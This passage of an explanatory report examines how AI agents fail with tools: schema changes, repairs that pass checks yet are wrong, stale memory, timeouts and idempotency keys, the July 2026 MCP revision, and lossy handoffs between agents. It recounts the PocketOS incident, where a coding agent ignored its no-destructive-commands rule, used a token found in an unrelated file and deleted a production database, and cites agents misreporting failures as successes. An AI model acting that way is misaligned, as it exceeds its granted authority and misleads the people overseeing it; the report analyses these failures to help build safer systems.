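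The researchers also invented the interface changes they tested. When they compared these with 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, six entries matched their changes to descriptions or schemas, three resembled their added tools, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment did not cover.

### Repairs that pass their checks and are still wrong

A validator can check that a repaired call fits the new schema, but not that it still does what the shop wants. If the supplier replaces `amount` with `amount_cents`, a careless repair may copy the old 45 into the new field, so the customer receives 45 cents.

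Running the repaired code is a stronger check, but it can also miss errors. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that had to keep working after an upgrade of Python, Node.js or SQLite. Its 73 tasks covered 60 documented changes. Some changes caused an error, while others were silent. For example, Python's `sum()` began to return a more accurate result, which no longer matched the totals in stored ledgers. For each task, the researchers listed possible repairs, ran every one on the new version and used hidden tests to find which were correct.

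A check that used only typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the release note cut this to 6.5%. Both versions of the check blocked 1.0% of the correct repairs.

The refund pipeline could need such an input too. Suppose an agent reads in the release note that amounts are now whole cents and updates the shop's code to send `int(amount) * 100`. This correctly turns 45 into 4500, but it also turns 45.50 into 4500, because `int` drops the fraction before the multiplication. The repair would pass a test with a $45 refund but fail one with $45.50.

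A model can write these inputs without access to the program. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model, worked from the release note, the requirement and a typical example. The check let through 7.0% of the wrong repairs when it used up to three of the model's inputs per task. The researchers had planned to keep only the inputs that the model labelled as still requiring the old output. That filter raised the share let through to 15.7%, because the model often mislabelled the inputs that best exposed the change.

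The menus make these percentages somewhat artificial. When wrong repairs that matched the old output on typical inputs were added, 16.8% of them still passed with the extra input. When models wrote whole programs instead, the extra input cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna figures are based on few wrong programs, but they may still be a sign that a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to catch.

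### Outdated knowledge in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes on which tool calls worked so they don't have to rediscover how a tool behaves. If the tool changes, those notes may be wrong. Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls version tracking and validation of stored tool-use records "essential but rarely implemented".

After a tool's commands change, persistent memory can reduce or increase how often agents use commands that no longer work. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), it reduced these stale calls from 3.67 to 2.05 per task for Qwen 3.6 27B and from 0.93 to 0.44 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, presumably because the agents could record the new commands. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it increased them from 2.38 to 2.76.

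*Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on silent tool changes, which, unlike a stale command, produce no error. Agents with successful experience of a tool stopped checking its results. After the change they reported failures as successes, and when the documentation was incomplete they did worse than agents with no experience. Neither version labels on the stored notes nor pointers to the documentation reliably helped. Checking the result did, but it required extra model calls. If the pricing agent remembers that `{"amount": 45}` once paid $45, it would need to look up what the customer received, because the tool's success message would be the same after a switch to cents.

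### Versions, deprecation periods and compatibility tests

Software makers have long used version numbers to manage interface changes. A version number identifies one exact state of an interface, so a caller can stay on version 1 until its developers have tested version 2. By a common convention, a change in the first number means that existing callers may break. Version numbers help only if the maker recognises that a change matters and the caller detects the new number.

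*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the MCP registry, a public directory of servers, and found that it does not version tool definitions. Among servers with several versions, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination under the same identifier, judging only by the fields that the registry does version. The paper recommends versioning tool definitions and publishing machine-readable comparisons between versions. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) looked at 1,723 applications and found no equivalent of a package manager, the software that normally records which version of each dependency a program uses.

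Software can compare versions of an interface automatically, though the output can be long. *DeltaMCP* (2026) used an existing program to compare versions of Microsoft's descriptions of its Azure cloud services. The raw differences exceeded 500,000 tokens per pair of versions, so *DeltaMCP* split them up and gave a model only the part that concerned one tool.

A deprecation period keeps the old interface working for an announced time after the new one appears. The payment supplier could accept both `amount` in dollars and `amount_cents` for six months, log which shops still send the old field, and contact them. This helps when the supplier can identify the callers and somebody still maintains them. It works less well without an end date. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that developers are slow to adopt breaking changes while an old interface still works, and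 that MCP sets no date for retiring its older protocol versions. Some servers stop working instead. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of valid remote servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

If the supplier lists the old and new payment tools side by side, an agent may confuse them and call the wrong one. It would be better to show agents only the new tool's definition while the server continues to accept calls to the old one.

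*SchemaCaps* (2026) compares two versions of an interface and defines a change as compatible if every old call stays valid. Adding an optional field passes this test, but renaming a field or adding a required one fails. The definition suits ordinary programs, which keep sending the same calls until someone edits them. It suits agents less well, because a model can read a new field name and adapt, but an added tool may confuse it. In the DICE-300 experiment, the test would have flagged the renamed fields, which lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 0.7 points, and passed the added tool, which lowered it by 4.7.

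Compatible changes can also let an agent do more than before. *SchemaCaps* found this in 14.5% of 580 compatible changes to MCP tools, although all the cases came from six servers. One server added arguments for local file paths to 37 tools.

The shop can cover more by adding two other tests, both run on a test account. One replays old payment messages and compares the payouts with the original refunds. The other runs the whole agent again on past complaints.

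| Change by the supplier | Check that old calls stay valid | Replay old messages and compare payouts | Rerun the agent on past complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` becomes `amount_cents` | Catches it | Catches it | Reveals whether the agent adapts |
| `amount` switches from dollars to cents | Misses it | Catches it | Catches a wrong payout |
| New tool `issue_credit` | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the agent picks the wrong tool |

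The supplier can run the first two tests before a release, but only the shop can run the third, because the supplier doesn't know which model the shop uses or which other tools are on its list. The shop would have to repeat the test after every change to the model, the host or any of those other tools. Even then, a rare mistake might not appear in a small sample of complaints.

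## Uncertain results, side effects and authority in tool use

A valid call to an unchanged tool can still go wrong after the agent sends it. Suppose the shop and its payment supplier have agreed to use dollars, and the agent sends a correct call for the $45 refund but gets back only "request timed out". The call may never have reached the tool, or the tool may have paid the refund and its reply was lost. If the agent calls again, it may pay the customer twice, and if it stops, the customer may get nothing.

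### Two histories with the same message

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a formal definition of this problem. Let *h* be the full history of a run, including events that the agent can't observe. Let Γ(*h*) be everything the interface shows the agent after *h*, and let *A*(*h*) be the set of next actions that are safe after *h* under the rules of the task. The interface is operationally ambiguous if there are two histories *h* and *h*′ for which

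Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h*′) and *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h*′) = ∅.

In the refund example, the tool paid the refund in *h* and never received the call in *h*′, but the agent gets the same timeout message in both. The safe action is to stop after *h* and to send the call again after *h*′, so the two sets of safe actions have no action in common.

A model's decision can depend only on what it receives, so a better model can't solve this by reasoning. Choosing at random doesn't help either. If the agent retries with probability *r*, it makes a mistake with probability *r* when the tool has paid and 1 − *r* when it hasn't, so the chance of a mistake is 50% or more in at least one case. A model that knows what usually causes a particular supplier's timeouts could be right most of the time, but it couldn't guarantee the right action in both cases.

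Whether a case is ambiguous under this definition depends on which actions the task allows. If the agent may pass the case to a member of staff, that action is safe after either history, so the case is no longer ambiguous under the definition. The member of staff still has to find out whether the money left the account, which requires a source of information the agent didn't have. Passing these cases to staff is probably good enough for a shop with two or three timeouts a month.

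### Revealing the state or making a retry safe

Wang describes two fixes, one for each half of the definition. The interface can show the agent different information in each case, or it can make a single action safe in both.

To reveal the state, the supplier could add a tool that lists the refunds on an order. After a timeout, the agent looks up the order, stops if it finds the $45 refund and retries if it doesn't. This can fail because the first call may still be waiting in a queue when the agent looks. The agent then finds no refund and sends a second call, and the tool carries out both. A "pending" status helps once the tool has received the call, but not while the call is still crossing the network.

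The other cure is to make the payment idempotent, so that sending the call twice has the same effect as sending it once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent already, but paying $45 is not. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a label that identifies one intended payment:

```json
{ "order": "7731", "amount": 45, "idempotency_key": "case-812-refund" }
```

When a call arrives, the tool checks its records for the key. If the key is already there, the tool returns the stored result without paying again. Otherwise, it pays and stores the result under that key. The agent can retry after any timeout without knowing what happened to the first call.

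This works only if both the tool and the agent handle the key correctly. The tool has to record the key and the payment as one step, or a crash between them could cause a double payment or none. The agent has to reuse the same key for every attempt. A model that invents a new one each time will defeat the scheme, so it is safer for the surrounding program to build the key from the case number. The tool should also reject a known key that arrives with a different amount. Otherwise, an agent that had corrected the amount might take the old result as confirmation of the new payment. The supplier also needs to state how long it keeps keys.

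A third option is to make the write conditional on a version number. Suppose every change to an order raises its version by one. The agent reads order 7731 at version 12 and asks the tool to pay only if that is still the version. If the first call made the payment, the order is now at version 13 and the tool rejects a retry that still specifies version 12. The tool must check the version and make the payment in one step, for the same reason as before.

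| Agent's action after the timeout | The first call paid | The first call never arrived | A member of staff has meanwhile refunded the order by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order's refunds, then decide | Stops | Pays once | Stops, if the list includes manual refunds |
| Retry with the same key | Gets the earlier result | Pays once | Pays a second refund |
| Retry only if the order is at version 12 | The tool refuses | Pays once | The tool refuses |

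The last column is a reason to combine the methods. A key only identifies repeats of the same request, so it doesn't detect the manual refund, which was a different request. With a version number, the agent's request is refused, but the agent learns only that the order has changed and still has to look up what changed.

### Testing the interface instead of the model

Wang tested these ideas with AFT-Bench, a benchmark that compares pairs of runs that differ only in their interface. Both runs in a pair had the same task, backend software, starting state, injected fault, control program and model. To simulate a lost reply, the test program let the backend complete the action and write its response, then dropped the response. Wang scored the runs from the backend's own records, so an agent got no credit for merely claiming success. A refusal counted as correct when the task's rules called for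 one.

Three models (Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol) each worked through six sets of tasks, which produced 2,385 rows of results. Three of the comparisons concern effects and their verification:

| Fault | What the better interface added | Error measured | Reduction, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply disappears after the action | Protection against repeated effects | Duplicate actions | 56.9 (37.5 to 76.4) |
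| Data or permissions change before the agent acts | Conditions on the action | Unsafe actions | 50.0 (30.6 to 68.1) |
| The tool reports the wrong outcome | A check of the actual outcome | False claims about the outcome | 27.8 (18.1 to 37.5) |

In a separate test on a database with permanent storage, the weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate actions and three unsafe ones, and the stronger interfaces led to neither.

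The benefit of checking the outcome varied a lot by model. It reduced false claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT, which was already cautious about what it reported. GPT also gained less from the protection against duplicates. All three models gained the full 100 points in recovery when the interface let them resume an interrupted job, and again when it kept a job's state after a crash. That result is almost guaranteed, because a model can't continue a job if nothing has kept a record of it. Still, the pattern fits the definition, in that a careful model can make up for some missing checks but can't recover information that the interface never provides.

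AFT-Bench measures how much an interface helps once a fault has occurred, and Wang says it doesn't estimate how often faults occur. The number of double payments an interface prevents depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a shop sends 10,000 refunds a month and one in 1,000 loses its reply after payment. That makes ten uncertain refunds, and a reduction of 56.9 points would prevent about six double payments a month. If only one in 100,000 loses its reply, the same interface would prevent about one double payment every year and a half. The percentages may not carry over to real payment systems, because most of the test environments were invented for the benchmark. But an idempotency key takes little work to add, and I expect most shops that let agents send money would want one even at the lower rate.

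### What the July 2026 revision of MCP leaves to applications

The MCP revision of 28 July 2026 makes some calls easier to track, but it doesn't make any of them safe to repeat. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the release candidate, describes the main change as a stateless core, which means servers no longer keep a session linking one request to the next. Each request carries everything needed to answer it, so any copy of the server can respond. A tool that has to keep track of state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model passes back in later calls. The maintainers have found that this often works better than hidden session data, because the model can reason about the identifier and use it across tools. However, the model has to copy the right identifier, and checking the call against a schema won't reveal that the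 identifier belongs to another customer's basket.

A client that follows the new rules for lost replies could pay twice with the original `pay_refund` tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client can no longer resume a broken response stream and must send the request again under a new ID. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) adds that the server must treat a closed stream as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as is practical. However, stopping work doesn't reverse a payment that has already been made. Because the request ID has to change, it can't serve as an idempotency key, so the supplier has to add the key as an ordinary argument.

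Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for slow operations. The server records the job, returns a task ID, and lets the client check the job's status even after a crash. This is the first of Wang's cures, with some gaps. Both sides must support the extension, the server decides which calls become tasks, and it doesn't have to honour a cancellation. If the connection fails before the task ID arrives, the client can't check the job's status, because the revision also removed the request that listed existing tasks.

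MCP also has labels for a tool's effects, which predate the revision. Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March post that a tool without labels counts as destructive and unsafe to repeat. These defaults are sensible, but a label is only a hint, and clients must not trust it unless they trust the server. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance published in May, warned that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and that developers may overlook it. The July revision didn't change that, so each application still has to decide whether a repeat is safe, whether to reject a write based on old data, and what counts as proof that an action succeeded.

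### Results that look right and are wrong

A well-formed wrong answer, unlike a timeout, doesn't alert the agent to a problem. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, includes four defects that come without an error code: an outdated value, conflicting values from two tools, an answer to a different question, and an empty result. In the refund pipeline, the order lookup might return last month's price or the price of another order. An empty list of earlier refunds might mean that there were none or that the search failed. All of these results could pass a check against the tool's output schema.

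*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice such results. Chen and colleagues cite the experiment in their work on silent changes after upgrades. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, in 1,920 trials. In most trials, a program between the agent and its tools introduced one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a result of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. A separate model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

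Agents reacted in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked normally, so some of their reactions to wrong values would probably have occurred even if the value had been correct. If such false alarms are equally likely in every trial and independent of real detection, agents detected about 44% of the wrong values, since (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44. The same correction gives 88% for explicit errors.

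The three explicit errors had almost identical detection rates, from 91.2% to 91.6%, even though they call for different responses, so agents seem to react mainly to the presence of an error message. Telling two Claude models to check every result didn't help them detect wrong values, and their detection rate went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan notes that a short warning did help in an earlier study, but the models there judged a single result on request and had no longer task to continue.

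Extra reasoning didn't help either. Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary models from the same families and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in how often they recovered. The tested models were small or are now old (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, and Qwen3), so current leading models may well do better.

Agents also cannot detect some wrong values from inside the task. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later tool calls may reveal the true state in time, too late or never. If the lookup returns $54 for a $45 order and nothing else in the conversation mentions the price, the agent has no reason to doubt it. Kraishan's 58.8% therefore depends partly on how often the tasks contained information that contradicted the wrong value.

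The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the simulated environments. After a wrong value, 60.4% of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs matched 63.3% of the time. Kraishan's explanation is that a value the agent only reads affects what it reports, not what it changes. A pricing agent is at greater risk because it uses the price it reads to decide how much money to send.

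The best protection is to compare the result with a separate record, such as the amount the shop originally charged to the customer's card. Checks after the payment need a separate record too, because an agent that looked up the $4,500 refund would have found the figure 4500 it had requested and reported success. For payments that are hard to reverse, the shop should compare the amounts before paying and use the later check to confirm that the payment arrived.

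Kraishan also found that, after a timeout, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of trials but repeated the same arguments three times in only 1.1%. A payment tool that detected duplicates by comparing whole messages would miss most of these retries, which is another reason to use a key that the model doesn't write.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday, and the same article puts the incident one day after an announcement on the 23rd, so the 24th is almost certainly right.

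According to Cybersecurity News, the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and sent a single delete request, for which Railway's interface did not require confirmation. The volume held production data, and the outage lasted about 30 hours.

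The first mismatch was over authority. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and believed its access was limited, but Railway accepted it for every action in the account. Cybersecurity News reported that Railway's command-line tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious.

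The two sides also disagreed about the effects of deletion. A volume deleted on Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while one deleted through the programming interface was gone at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated deployment scripts had long relied on requests running immediately. Cybersecurity News reported that the backups were in the same volume and disappeared with it, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. The company began rebuilding its bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab says, however, that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

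The agent's own conduct was a major cause. Its instructions prohibited running destructive commands without the user's approval. It used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, without checking the volume or reading the documentation. These actions are clear enough, but the agent's later confession is weak evidence of why it took them, since a model can produce a plausible explanation after the fact. This was not operational ambiguity in Wang's sense, because the agent could have stopped and asked, which would have been safe whether or not the volume held production data. Better judgment would therefore have prevented the deletion.

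Better interfaces would have limited the damage even with the same poor judgment. A token restricted to domains would have blocked the request, and a delayed deletion would have been easy to undo. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volumes deleted through the programming interface now also stay recoverable for 48 hours. According to Railway's documentation, one file-deletion command no longer runs for AI agents. The delay is the more dependable change because it works even when the software doesn't recognise that the caller is an agent.

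A confirmation step would help only if a person answers it. The July revision of MCP lets a server pause a call to ask a question, such as whether to delete three files, but the guide to its task extension tells clients to present such requests "to the user or model". An agent that has already decided to delete something would probably say yes. Limiting Railway's MCP server to a fixed set of tools also doesn't stop an agent from bypassing the server. The PocketOS agent avoided the interfaces designed for it and called the underlying one directly, and any agent that can run commands and find a broad token could do the same. Abdelwahab's argument that agents can't go rogue through the server because its tools are fixed is therefore too strong.

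The shop faces the same risk. If `pay_refund` times out, an agent trying to finish the job might find a credential for the shop's bank account and send the $45 by transfer. The idempotency key wouldn't help, because the bank has never received it. The shop can reduce this risk by denying the agent access to the bank credential and giving it a token that permits only refunds, up to the amount of the original charge. It could also ask the supplier to hold each refund for an hour, which would give staff time to cancel a mistake but make refunds slightly slower.

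## Handoffs between agents in one pipeline

Even with a safe payment tool, the shop can send the wrong refund if one agent leaves something out when it passes a case to the next. Suppose a $45 vase from a clearance sale arrives broken on order 7731. The sale terms allow "store credit only". The intake agent reads the complaint and the terms, then writes: "Order 7731 arrived broken. The customer wants a refund and qualifies for one." The pricing agent looks up the price and proposes `pay_refund` for $45, so the customer gets cash instead of store credit.

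Handoffs between the shop's own agents still fail. Neither agent has a reason to mislead the other, so the causes are more ordinary, and the shop can change the prompts, the message format and the software in between. Unverified claims from another party's agent are a separate problem.

### From the sender's knowledge to the receiver's assumptions

The condition can drop out at four stages:

1. The intake agent reads its sources. It may overlook the sale terms or fail to see that they matter.
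2. It writes the summary and leaves out whatever seems minor.
3. The framework, which is the software that runs the agents and moves messages between them, determines which messages and tool results the pricing agent receives.
4. The pricing agent fills the gaps. A summary that doesn't mention the payment method looks like one for an ordinary order, so the agent treats cash as settled.

The fourth stage shows the same ambiguity that Wang defined for timeouts, because an ordinary order and a clearance order can produce the same summary but require different actions. The pricing agent could avoid the mistake by looking up the sale terms, if it had access to them.

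The third stage requires no judgement from a model, but it can also fail. In PraisonAI, an open-source framework, an agent hands over a task by calling a handoff tool. The framework added the user's message to the chat history only after the model had processed that call, so the receiving agent never got the message and the handoff returned no task. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) collects this bug and 943 other reports. In one of the others, Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) wrongly filtered out events that the receiving agent needed. In another, ADK labelled one agent's reply as user input, and the next agent misread it. This last fault concerns authority. If the intake agent guesses that the customer would prefer cash, the pricing agent shouldn't receive that guess as an instruction.

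### Transcript, summary or structured record

Passing on the full transcript loses the least information. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the difference with 56 small text games whose rules the players had to discover. Each game's rules fit into 300 characters. A reference model reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with the rules and 0.6% without them.

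In one arrangement, a single agent played eight attempts and kept its whole history. In another, a chain of eight agents played one attempt each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight attempts, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four.

Two more arrangements separated the causes of the loss. When each new agent received the complete record, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself reduce performance. When each agent received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the records of all earlier attempts, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Summarising earlier summaries therefore caused most of the loss, and the length limit caused less. In the refund pipeline, each agent should write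 its summary from the original case rather than from the summary it received.

Telling writers to structure their notes as a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open did little to solve Liu's problem, because a writer can't record a rule it hasn't worked out. The shop's case is easier because somebody has already written the rule down, and the intake agent only has to copy it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested handoffs of this easier kind. In each invented office task, a first agent correctly identified a condition that blocked an action, such as a missing security approval for sending out a document. The handoff was written in a second step, and another agent then chose an action without seeing the full policy. In one example, the handoff mentioned the approval but called it a formality, and the last agent asked to send the document.

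One part of the experiment compared different amounts of compression, with 48 runs of each:

| How the condition reached the last agent | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25.0% | 0% |
| Normal handoff | 100% | 54.2% |
| Two heavier forms of compression | 100% | 83.3% and 79.2% |

The last column probably overstates the danger, because the last agent's default instructions were to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. An agent following those instructions would go ahead once a handoff had turned the condition into a caveat, but an agent with ordinary instructions might ask first. The middle column depends less on the last agent's instructions and is more worrying for the shop.

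Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding four fields: a label that says to stop, the unmet condition, the person who can resolve it, and a permitted alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The stop label mattered most. Without it, 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action, while leaving out any one of the other fields led to none. For the broken vase, such a record could look like this:

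```json
{
  "order": "7731",
  "problem": "arrived broken",
  "restriction": {
    "do_not": "pay_refund",
    "unless": "the sale terms are waived",
    "who_can_waive": "store manager",
    "instead": "issue_credit"
  }
}
```

Telling the last agent to check for authorisation worked almost as well, with 1.6% forbidden actions, although the handoffs were as damaged as before. This fix suits a handoff that still mentions the condition. The intake agent's summary doesn't mention store credit, so the pricing agent would need access to the sale terms for such a check to help.

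Summaries can also add permissions and restrictions that the record doesn't support. Chu (2026) looked for these in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*. In summaries from two open-weight models, AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of cases and invented permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. The readers checked only summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rates could be higher. An invented "refund approved" would cost the shop more than an invented restriction, which mostly causes delay.

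One vague line in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval," caused part of the trouble. When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, the rate of invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new kinds of task. The agents asked for necessary approvals about as often as before.

| What the sender passes on | What can go missing | "Store credit only" in the refund |
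|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Little at first, but a long text can bury a point or exceed the model's input limit | Present, if the pricing agent notices it |
| Summary | Anything the writer overlooked or thought minor, and the force of a condition | Missing, or softened to "store credit preferred" |
| Structured record | Anything without a field | Present, if there is a field and the intake agent fills it in correctly |

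A transcript has another drawback here. It gives the agent that sets the amount the customer's own words, including any demand for $500. The shop would probably do best with a structured record for binding conditions, plus the order number and a tool for looking up the original terms. The agent could then look up any condition that the record has no field for.

### How often handoffs fail

Nobody seems to have measured how often handoffs fail in working systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual baseline, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It sorted the failures in 1,642 traces (logs of complete runs) from seven frameworks into 14 modes. Inter-agent misalignment, in which agents fail to track or respond to each other's roles, knowledge or intentions, accounted for 32.3% of the failures. The rest were problems of system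 design or of checking the result. One misalignment mode is proceeding despite an ambiguity instead of asking, as the pricing agent does when it assumes cash.

Human experts developed the categories by closely analysing 150 traces, and a language model labelled the full set. The agents also ran on models that are now old.

Two more recent studies appeared in October 2026. In one, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates in which several open-weight models answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. 3,543 debates ended with a wrong answer, and they analysed the 3,211 of those that had lasted more than one round. GPT-5.4-nano, a small commercial model, summarised each failed debate and tagged its errors. Three people each annotated a sample of 200 debates, and the automatic labels matched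 their agreed labels fairly well (F1 of 0.84 for the detailed categories).

Agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of the failed debates and reached agreement badly, for example too early, in 83.4%. The first figure is high almost by definition, because these debates ended with wrong answers. A comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful, since the model that labelled those didn't know the outcome. The model found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but a wrong framing of the question persisted in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones.

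This fits the account of the fourth stage, in which a receiver treats an earlier statement as settled. In a debate, though, every agent sees the original question, while the pricing agent in a pipeline may see only a summary. Letting the debating agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't significantly reduce it.

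Rehman and colleagues studied 944 bug reports. Of these, 62 concerned coordination and handoffs, 42 concerned context that agents lost from shared memory, and 36 concerned agents that saw inconsistent versions of the same state. Together, these three groups make up about 15% of the reports. Only 12 reports concerned malformed messages between agents.

The selection of reports makes such shares uncertain. The researchers started with 22,848 closed reports from 21 popular projects. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and one researcher narrowed these to 944. In a trial on 500 random reports, the model and two human readers agreed on 90.4%, but their counts imply that the model missed 20 of the 102 reports the people had selected. A rate of 102 in 500 would mean about 4,700 relevant reports in the full collection, five times the final 944.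 Either the final selection was much stricter than the trial or it missed many relevant reports.

MAST's 32.3% is a share of the failures that occurred on test tasks, and Rehman's figures are shares of what users of popular projects chose to report, so none of these shares is a failure rate in the field. Two shops could each attribute a third of their failures to misalignment even if 1% of refunds failed at one and 40% at the other. Some researchers confuse test results with field rates. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) write that multi-agent systems "fail in production at rates between 41% and 87%" and cite Cemri and colleagues, whose rates came from benchmarks.

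Bug reports also leave out failures that nobody notices, and these may be the majority. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, built a test suite from 12 example systems and recorded what happened in repeated runs. They classed 75.17% of failures as silent, meaning that the system returned a plausible but unusable answer and raised no error:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
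| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% |
| Empty answer | 15.96% |
| Exception (the program reported an error) | 6.38% |
| Timeout | 1.86% |
| Other | 0.54% |

The first two rows add up to almost exactly the silent share, so Ma and colleagues apparently counted empty answers as explicit failures. A program can easily detect an empty answer, but only if someone has written a check for it. Exceptions and timeouts, which produce an error without such a check, were only about 8% of the total. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, assigned the types, and other models often disagreed about a failure's type, so the distinction between silent and explicit failures is probably more reliable than the exact breakdown.

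These figures cover whole runs, and many of the failures may not have involved a handoff, but one recurring failure clearly did. In a system with a planner and an executor, the executor returned the correct answer, but the agent responsible for revising the plan kept rejecting it until the run timed out. The two agents applied different standards for how much evidence was enough to finish.

### Deadlock and the order of actions

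Agents can exchange complete, accurate messages and still get stuck because of the sequence in which they act. Suppose the shop handles several cases at once, and an agent must lock both the order record and the customer's account before it changes either. A deadlock occurs if one agent locks the order record and waits for the account while another has locked the account and waits for the order record.

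*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the classic version of this problem, the dining philosophers. Five agents sit in a circle with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and an agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At every step, each agent takes the left fork, takes the right fork, puts down what it holds, or waits. If all five take the left fork at the same time, nobody can eat.

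Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, had the most trouble. The researchers kept the model fixed and changed the rules around it:

| Rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Runs | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| All agents act at once, without messages | 30 | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% |
| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, odd-numbered the left | 20 | 0% |
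| Agents act one at a time | 30 | 0% |

One round of messages probably fails because the agents all announce their plans at once and have no chance to adjust them. With three rounds, they can settle who goes first. A one-paragraph rule in the prompt about which fork to take first achieves the same without any messages.

The samples are small, so zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The measure is also strict, because a run counted as a deadlock as soon as every fork was taken and nobody could eat, even though an agent could still have put its fork down.

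Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiment shows that a change of rules can remove most of one model's failures, which helps a developer who can't change the model. But their conclusion that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome is too strong. Under the default rules, deadlock rates ranged from 25.0% for GPT-5.2 to 90.0% for Gemini, compared with 13.3% for agents that acted at random. Even when agents took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of runs because it chose to wait so often that the runs reached their time limit.

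The shop's contract lacks a clause requiring every agent to lock the order record before the customer's account. The software that grants the locks can enforce this rule, which is safer than relying on each agent to follow its prompt.

### Typed messages and a closed list of actions

GitHub, the code-hosting company, recommends more structure at every boundary. Davis, writing on the company's blog, advises developers to give every message between agents a schema, to make agents choose from a closed list of actions, and to enforce both through MCP. A message that breaks its schema then fails at once, and the system can retry it, repair it or pass it to a person. Davis attributes most failures in multi-agent workflows to "missing structure, not model capability", but gives no data. The recorded failures allow a rough test of the advice:

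| Recorded failure | Would a typed message or closed list have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| In CrewAI, a manager agent passed a dictionary where the delegation tool required text | Yes, the tool's schema exposed the mismatch |
| In PraisonAI, the user's message never reached the second agent | It would have raised an error, if the task was a required field that couldn't be empty |
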